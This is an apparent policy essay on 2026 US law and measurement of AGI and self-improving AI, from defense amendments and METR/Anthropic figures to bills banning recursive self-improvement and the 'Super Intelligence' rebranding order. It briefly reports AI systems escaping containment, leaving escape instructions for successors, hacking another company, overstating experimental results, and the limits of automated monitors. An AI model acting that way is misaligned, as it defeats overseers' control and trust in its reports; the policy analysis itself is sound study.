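In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a larger and more permanent place for AGI in defense law. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, with no expiry date. The initiative would run war games about AGI, work with AI companies and data-center operators to plan for an emergency, and keep a classified database of China's military AI programs. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience.

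Harrigan's definition is the most detailed of those before Congress in these two years. It covers systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion, research and "self-improvement". Good and Yudkowsky had treated self-improvement as the cause of superintelligence, but here it is one item in a test for AGI. The human comparison is odd for this item, because no human is an expert at rewriting their own mind. Presumably the comparison is with the engineers who improve AI systems, in which case the test resembles the measures of automated AI research that the 2024 memorandum had called for.

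The amendment would also have the Pentagon write its own definitions of several tiers of AGI, based on dangerous abilities such as strategic deception or producing ever more powerful AI. This is a sensible answer to the difficulty that Section 1535 leaves open, because it is easier for an intelligence officer to look for evidence that a Chinese system does AI research unaided than for evidence that it is "general", and because a system may reach one tier years before another.

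Two other clauses recall the Manhattan Project. One would have officials study the rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, as a model for keeping AGI from spreading. The other would have them assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build AGI, along with its location and chain of command. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone had discussed nearly the same questions, and the idea had circulated widely by 2026, so some influence is likely, although the amendment names no source. Harrigan asked for an assessment, whereas the U.S.-China Commission had wanted a funded program.

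The amendment as a whole may have drawn on With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports military veterans in Congress. In March it had suggested adding AGI threats to the chief AI officer's responsibilities and China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. Harrigan is a veteran and the amendment covers a similar subject, but this does not establish that he used the list.

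Harrigan submitted his amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may debate. Submission alone did not make it part of the bill, so the text he offered is evidence of what one member wanted. The House Armed Services Committee had already approved its version of the fiscal 2027 act in early June. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the two chambers' committee drafts covered autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI, among other subjects. They mentioned no AGI initiative.

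The Senate's version, S. 4784, came out of committee on June 15. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes a spending bill drafted in mid-November, still refers to the defense act by that number, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet enacted a common text. In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the office that Harrigan wanted to put in charge the Super Intelligence Office but kept its mission the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Section 1535 remains in force until December 31, 2027. The committee and its duty to plan for AGI will then lapse unless Congress renews them.

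## Self-improving AI as a subject of American policy in 2026

The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to plan for AGI but left out AI that builds better AI. That idea became a separate subject of policy during 2026, as AI companies delegated much of their research to their own models, evaluators published figures on how much, and members of Congress proposed to measure, manage or forbid the practice.

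The figures and the proposals cover two different situations. A supervised coder is an AI that writes most of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments and decide what to train. An autonomous researcher is an AI that runs the whole cycle alone, from the first idea to a trained successor. Anthropic already had a supervised coder in its model Claude, which was writing 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and the company wrote that it had not yet built one. This definition is close to Good's idea but excludes Yudkowsky's supervised programmer with a self-improving tool.

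### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries the same task six times. METR uses the results from many tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee may need much less than two hours for the same task.

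On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The same update included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding by letting it try repeatedly and checking the results automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a research topic was a good choice.

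The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across the different ways it treated uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be as short as about 4 hours or as long as 23. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

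These results are strong evidence about the supervised coder, which receives a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence about an autonomous researcher, which would also have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

### Who leads the research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude already led. The post also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

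*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how employees did each kind of task, and another graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level below full autonomy, an AI does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. In August Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and an employee, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

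The estimate's obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. The share of work an AI leads is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the shared work, or smaller if someone has to redo what Claude did.

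The post's figures on oversight show what "supervised" can mean in practice. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another automatic system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review and passed about 50 of them to human reviewers. Employees also check work as they use it, but software does nearly all of the systematic monitoring. A law that exempts AI research "under human supervision" would have to specify how much supervision it requires.

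### A training method the models did not find

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent something new, a part of the cycle that the other measurements mostly miss. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model has to discover a better training method and show by experiment that it works. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper by human researchers, which the tested models had not seen.

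The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, though their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that an autonomous researcher already existed, but it is a single comparison and a demanding one. The human method was published because it worked, while many other human projects fail and go unreported. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and budget. Even so, a model that misreports its own failures would be a poor choice to run research unsupervised, because its mistakes would carry over into the next model.

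### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic, with access to staff, internal data and unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, which implies a pace of about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

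Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is when employees use software to write other software. That question is fair for a supervised AI coder but has less force for an autonomous AI researcher, because a lineage of such systems would be improving itself in the ordinary sense.

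Readers drew different conclusions from the doubled pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. In his account, a more capable model supplies more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces a more capable model. This feedback loop accelerates only if the steps together are strong enough without an increase in the supply of chips.

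A small model shows why a doubled pace does not settle the matter. Suppose people's work alone would improve a system by 10 units in a year, and each unit of improvement lets AI contribute k further units. Then

total improvement = 10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k), for k below 1

If k is 0.5, the total is 20 units, twice what people would have achieved alone, and the extra gains die away unless people keep adding more. If k is 0.9, the total is 100. Each round produces at least as much as the one before only when k reaches 1, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. A laboratory could therefore double its pace with AI and still be well short of a self-sustaining loop. It could also reach that point soon afterward, because better models may raise k.

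Davidson thought the doubling ruled out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would keep AI labor from helping much. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only at ever larger scales, which would tie progress to the chip supply.

### An order about cyberattacks

Most of these results appeared after the government had begun to act. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which focuses on hacking. It directs agencies to strengthen their computer defenses and to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention self-improvement, automated AI research, AGI or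 loss of control.

Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as a basis for compulsory licenses. It presents AI as a source of American "global AI dominance" and hackers as the main danger, and it does not treat losing control of an AI system as a risk.

The order would cover a model capable of autonomous AI research only if the model were also very good at hacking. A model that can do AI research can probably find software weaknesses too, since both depend on programming. But the 30-day period is tied to release, and a company may never release the model it uses for research. The 2024 memorandum had at least directed the government to test whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models.

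Senator Jim Banks noticed the gap within three days. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported on June 5 that he had written to the administration supporting the order and calling it a blueprint for dealing with other dangers. He urged officials to account in voluntary testing for the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention. Banks had raised "recursive improvement" with the Pentagon in March, mainly as a way for one country to gain a lasting lead, but in June he treated it as something for civilian testers to look for. His description fits the autonomous researcher but not the supervised coder, because people constantly intervene in the coder's work.

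### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was unusual because the signatories were building the technology they wanted governments to be able to slow down. The risk was to everyone, and the signatories did not present the tools as a way for the United States to beat China.

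The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the statement in August in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the statement relied on three claims without giving specific reasons for them: that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to set the pace was a good response.

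Their report also made a distinction that was missing from most of the debate. It defines "automated AI R&D" as "any use of AI to accelerate AI R&D", which includes the supervised coder, and reserves "fully automated AI R&D" for cases where AI systems run the entire process, as the autonomous researcher would. The first definition is broad enough to include a programmer who uses a chatbot to find a bug, so it is suitable for gathering statistics but not for a ban.

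On the first claim, they found good evidence that AI was improving at software engineering and weaker evidence that it was improving at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers given similar time closed 23 percent. The Next Web reported that in another Anthropic experiment, Claude's choice of the next research step was at least as good as a human's 64 percent of the time by April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November. These results suggest that research taste will not always be limited to humans, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and Epoch's test a few months later suggested the opposite.

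They were less certain about the second claim. Automated research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive much later, such as help with biological attacks, and it could reduce human oversight. They described a test in which an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape containment. If such a model were in charge of building its successor, it could weaken the safeguards on purpose. A company might also keep a much stronger model than the one it sold to the public, and gain power over everyone else. This last danger is close to Bostrom's concern about a project with a decisive advantage, although it doesn't require anyone to dominate the world.

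Fist and colleagues turned "pacing" into a conditional rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and researchers to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety research. They stressed that progress could still be much faster than it was in 2026.

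The 23 recommendations were meant to be worthwhile even if the danger never arrived, much like the policies the White House had preferred in 2016. They included a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, and a consortium to develop ways of verifying what happens inside a data center. Unlike the 2016 policies, some of these measures, such as verification, would make it possible to impose a limit later.

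Their program also contains an unresolved tension. They wanted tighter controls on China's access to chips, but they also wanted American and Chinese officials to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress. The controls may give Washington something to bargain with, or they may convince Beijing that any agreement is another way to keep China behind. A lead that lets the United States slow down safely is also worth having only if the country does slow down.

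### Bills that would measure it

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act named the subject more plainly than any other bill. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, the North Carolina Republican who had proposed an AGI initiative at the Pentagon, sponsored it. The bill responds directly to "Pacing the Frontier", according to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, so the link between the two is documented in this case.

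The bill would direct CAISI to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". Evaluators could ask a company for figures on AI-driven development, including how much work was completed without human review. Tests before release would have to cover a system's ability to do AI research. Whitesides argued that small errors could compound once AI systems train other AI systems. He and Harrigan also pointed to an incident the month before, when an AI system had escaped from an internal test and broken into another company's computers without any federal agency knowing in advance.

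CAISI's figures would place the supervised AI coder and the autonomous AI researcher at different points on one scale. This is the bill's main strength, because the change from one to the other is likely to be gradual, and a scale avoids the argument over where to draw the line between them. The share of work done without human review is a better measure than the share of code an AI writes, since it would rise sharply if people stopped checking. But evaluators could request that figure only from companies that had agreed to testing, and a company worried about its result could decline to take part.

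The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, instead makes certain abilities reportable even in a model the company never releases. Fist and colleagues quote its wording, which covers a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research or development. "Materially accelerate" describes the supervised coder very well, but an engineer normally tells a coding model what to do, so whether the bill covers it depends on the word "unprompted". The same word could exempt an autonomous researcher started with a single instruction to build a better model. A drafter could fix this by referring to how much work a system does between human decisions.

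The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, largely avoids the problem of definition. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would cover both kinds of AI if a company used them on its own research. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a way to suspend or shut down AI systems in an emergency. It addresses the possibility that an American company cannot stop a system it has built, whereas Moran's question at the 2025 House hearing was how to keep China from using AI to do its own AI research.

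### Bills that would stop it

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and violators could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

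The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can pursue broad goals for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. The supervised coder would not meet the last condition as long as it changed only what people approved, but the testing rules would still apply if its training exceeded the threshold. An autonomous researcher might meet the conditions on autonomy and self-modification but fail the one on breadth, if it excelled at AI research but was mediocre at most other things. In Good's argument, that narrow ability is enough to begin the process of self-improvement, so a definition that requires breadth could miss the start of that process.

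In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar moved from testing to prohibition with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

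The obvious objection to a ban on precursors is that it would also cover ordinary tools. The magazine Reason made this objection in the headline of a November article, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...". The problem is real because a model's abilities do not depend on how a company uses it. One office can use a model as a supervised coder, while another gives the same model fewer checks and more computing time in an attempt to create an autonomous researcher. A law that defines a precursor by what a model can do may forbid both uses. Enforcing a definition based on use would require inspectors to see how the company uses the model internally.

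In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported. The best argument for including precursors draws on Russell's admission to senators in 2023 that nobody could yet identify which earlier systems might lead to uncontrollable ones. A ban on only finished superintelligence might take effect too late to enforce. That argument justifies some breadth, but it also means the sponsors cannot know how much harmless AI they would forbid.

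Casar's narrower ban answers part of the objection, since most people who use AI are not trying to train its successor. Its effect would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the term meant any AI that helps build better AI, using a supervised AI coder to develop models would be illegal, and every leading laboratory would be breaking the law. Under Anthropic's definition, the ban would cover only AI that does this research autonomously, and companies could keep automating the work as long as a human gave the final approval.

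| Proposal | Supervised coder | Autonomous researcher | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if very good at hacking | Only if very good at hacking | Voluntary access before release |
| Banks's letter, June 2026 | No | Yes | Consideration in voluntary tests |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes, as a measurement | Yes, as a measurement | Tests and requests for company data |
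| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only if it acts unprompted | Probably | Report to the government |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Compulsory evaluation before release |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Depends on the definition | Yes | Prohibition |

### Wang's warning

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, and Wang took it as a sign of what was coming. Wang found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over an intelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence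 on humans* (Giella, 2026). *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reported his concern that research might advance faster than people could understand or monitor.

Wang had already warned in "Superintelligence Strategy", which he co-wrote in 2025, that a full-speed "intelligence recursion" would probably end in a loss of control, but that paper focused on rival states. In the essay passages that Giella quotes, humanity loses control and the AI industry has to change course. Wang criticized colleagues for treating superintelligence as inevitable, which he called "lazy thinking". The change in focus makes sense, since Wang had moved from selling data to the Pentagon to running AI research at one of the companies concerned.

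Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that members of Congress were quoting the warning within hours to support a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who already backed the Sanders-Casar bill, asked how many more engineers would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

Wang pointed to a milder remedy, writing that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on every laboratory to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. This resembles the reallocation that Fist and colleagues proposed, and Anthropic's figures on how it divides its chips show that a company can report such a number. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of users. However, a limit on research's share of computing power would still let the amount grow, because the total keeps growing.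 If a company cut its research share from 50 percent to 10 percent while doubling its chips every year, it would return to its original amount of research computing in about two years and four months.

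## The order to call all AI Super Intelligence

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, instructed officials in the US executive branch to call every AI system "Super Intelligence," however modest. Nearly eight weeks later, in November, Alexandr Wang used almost the same word when he warned that superintelligence was arriving. Older terms in defense and policy documents had changed meaning gradually as each writer adapted them, but the order gave "superintelligence" a second official meaning in a day.

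### What agencies must write

*The government stops saying AI* (2026), Inside the Suits' running log of agency responses, quotes the order's main clause, which requires the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The clause also says the branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. The rule covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. It applies as far as the law permits and sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

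The order does not change the wording of older documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless changed separately. A president cannot amend a statute by order, agencies usually have to follow a formal procedure to revise a regulation, and changing a contract generally requires the other party's agreement. Trump could have told agencies to reissue their old reports and plans, but the order does not require it, so the AI Action Plan of 2025 keeps its name.

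The White House did not fully follow this rule. Inside the Suits noted that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the new name, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". The Biden administration's documents do not use that phrase.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, which Congress enacted as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. It covers any machine-based system, regardless of its level of ability, that can pursue objectives defined by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

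### The spam filter

An ordinary spam filter meets this definition. It runs on a machine, and people have given it the objective of keeping unwanted mail out of an inbox. It predicts whether each message is spam and decides where to put it, which changes a virtual environment.

The prediction can be very simple. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 10 percent of spam but only 0.1 percent of other mail. The chance that a message containing the word is spam is

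(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 99 percent

Programmers were building mail filters in the 1990s. Such a filter is now officially called Super Intelligence, although it can only sort mail. Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

The definition also refers to "human-defined objectives", so it may not cover a machine that has adopted goals of its own, the kind of system Vinge feared most. A lawyer could argue that such a machine is covered because its makers defined its original objectives, but the case is less clear than for a spam filter. The definition does cover Russell's King Midas machine, which pursues a badly chosen goal that people gave it.

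| System | Super Intelligence under the order | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No |
| Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI command software | Yes | No |
| Leading general-purpose model of late 2026 | Yes | No, though it exceeds people in some domains |
| Superhuman system pursuing goals that people set | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman system pursuing goals of its own | Arguable | Yes |

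### Why the president wanted a new name

Trump tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly about a week before he signed the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). MIT Technology Review instead placed the poll on X and included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" among the options, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

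The order itself gives a more technical reason. It says that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence", and that frontier systems amplify human ingenuity rather than merely imitate parts of human intelligence. The fact sheet's similar objection is that the old name implies a copy of human thinking.

The historical claim is doubtful. John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They also listed self-improvement as a topic to study, ten years before Good published his paper. Although current systems exceed what anyone could build in 1955, they do not exceed what the four men imagined.

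The reasons also apply to only part of what the order renames. A grander name has some justification for frontier systems, which can now do original mathematics. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, made roughly this argument to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, saying that the name acknowledges where the technology is already heading. But the order applies the name to everything in the statutory definition, including software that has not moved in that direction.

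Neither the poll nor the stated reasons show that Trump took the name from Bostrom. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) described the plan in *'Super Intelligence'* as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". On December 4 Trump said people were already calling the technology super intelligence, which suggests he picked up the word from the AI industry. The word therefore likely has an indirect link to the older literature, but the definition, which comes entirely from the US Code, has none.

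In the same remarks, Trump came close to raising the older worry about control. He said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The official definition gives agencies no way to tell when a system has reached that point.

### Two vocabularies

Lawyers objected mainly to the practical consequences. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Dickey pointed out that companies would read about "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts and their own policies still used "AI". The two terms might refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. Wiley Rein's lawyers had a similar concern about international technical standards, which the United States does not write alone.

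The next day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. A company that sells the same program to the Pentagon and a California agency may now have to describe it differently to each, and have its lawyers make sure both descriptions clearly refer to the same product.

Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, noted that the new name does not mark a new technological milestone, and that academics and companies generally use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate.

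The confusion is worst in arguments about whether to build superhuman machines. In November Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", while Bernie Sanders was campaigning to ban superintelligence. They disagree about AI policy, but Trump's statement covers all AI, while Sanders's bill targets its most powerful forms. Someone who supports ordinary AI, such as spam filters, but opposes uncontrollable machines could agree with both of them.

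### A sentence in a Pentagon memo

A defense official might recommend that "the department should keep Super Intelligence out of nuclear command until people can reliably control it," meaning a future system that could outwit its operators. Under the order's definition, the recommendation also covers any existing software that helps sort satellite images or predict when a radar will need repair. A reader who takes it literally might remove useful programs, while a reader who knows that the term covers all AI might dismiss the warning as too broad to be serious.

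An officer could also make the opposite error and trust a target recommendation from a program called "Super Intelligence" more than ordinary pattern-matching deserves. At the House hearing in 2025, Thomas Mahnken worried about Chinese commanders trusting an AI system's plan too much. An inflated name could encourage the same mistake among Americans, though no one has tested this.

The official has several ways around the problem, but none is very good. Specialists use the one-word spelling, "superintelligence", but it sounds the same as "Super Intelligence" in a briefing and looks nearly the same on a slide. "Artificial superintelligence" is clearer, and the order does not expressly replace that phrase, but it keeps the word that the president wanted to remove. "Artificial general intelligence" appears in Section 1535, the law that requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but Congress left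 the term undefined.

Section 1535 created a committee that must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Because the order covers reports, the committee would have to answer Congress's questions about AI and AGI in a document that calls all AI Super Intelligence. The law and the order also define AI slightly differently, since Section 1535 uses the definition in the defense act for fiscal 2019 and the order uses the one in the act for fiscal 2021.

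Describing a system's abilities would work better than using any of these names, because a description such as "a system that can design and train its successor without human help" means the same thing before and after the order. Harrigan took this approach when proposing tiers of AGI in June, three months before the order.

The order also makes it harder to trace ideas through government documents. Before September 29, "superintelligence" in a federal report was a fairly good sign that its writer had encountered the literature on AI risk, at least indirectly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has since asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centers, a use unrelated to the work of Good or Bostrom. The term's presence in a federal document now shows only that the writer complied with the order, so readers have to check what the writer means by it.

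### The accord and the Force

Six technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, signed voluntary commitments on the same day as the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the commitments were separate from the order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

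Trump called the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the commitments reported so far are more ordinary than the name suggests. A reader of Bostrom would expect such an accord to address whether and how to build machines far more capable than people. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These measures might help control a superhuman system, but a company also needs them for the models it already sells.

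On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Inside the Suits, Clayton leads it jointly with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and the federal personnel office. Giella calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force, and the Reuters headline calls it an "AI task force". The Force's name does not indicate whether it deals with hypothetical machines or present ones, and under the order's definition it could deal with both.

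### How far agencies had switched by December

The change was slow at first, even at the White House. On October 2, when the order appeared in the Federal Register, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov page and none of "Super Intelligence". By October 29, the page was titled SI.gov and did not use "AI". In *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report that an internal cable extended the rule to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles.

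Giella found in early December that officials had mostly complied, but that several agencies were using both terms. Together, her examples and the earlier reports from Inside the Suits and Newsroom America are mixed.

| Agency | New wording | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| White House | "Lead the World in SI" in the website's menu by October 29 | One "AI.Gov" link still in the menu that day |
| Pentagon | Super Intelligence Office and SI.mil, November | Project Meridian announced in the old terms the day after the order |
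| State Department | Pax Silica, a supply-chain program, described as an effort on "Super Intelligence" | "AI" four times further down the same page |
| Department of Energy | Awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" | "AI" in half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science |
| Federal Trade Commission | None reported | "Superintelligence", as one word, in a press release |
| National Institutes of Health | Banners warning visitors that they may see both terms | Both terms during the transition |

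These lapses may not violate the order, which sets no deadline for switching and exempts older documents. Some are also hard to fix. The Energy Department has a project called AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, and replacing "AI" with "SI" would break the acronym.

The Pentagon went further than most agencies when it renamed its chief AI office on November 13. Cameron Stanley, the office's head, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Pentagon's domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Stanley almost certainly used "sovereign" to mean under national control, as governments usually do when discussing AI. In Bostrom's book, though, a "sovereign" is an AI with an open-ended mandate to act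 in the world on its own, so a reader who knows the book could take the statement as a plan to hand over military power to a machine.

### The definition due on November 28

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with any changes to the statutory definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met the November 28 deadline. The proposal goes to the president first, so Trump could have received it without the public seeing it. On December 6, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning.

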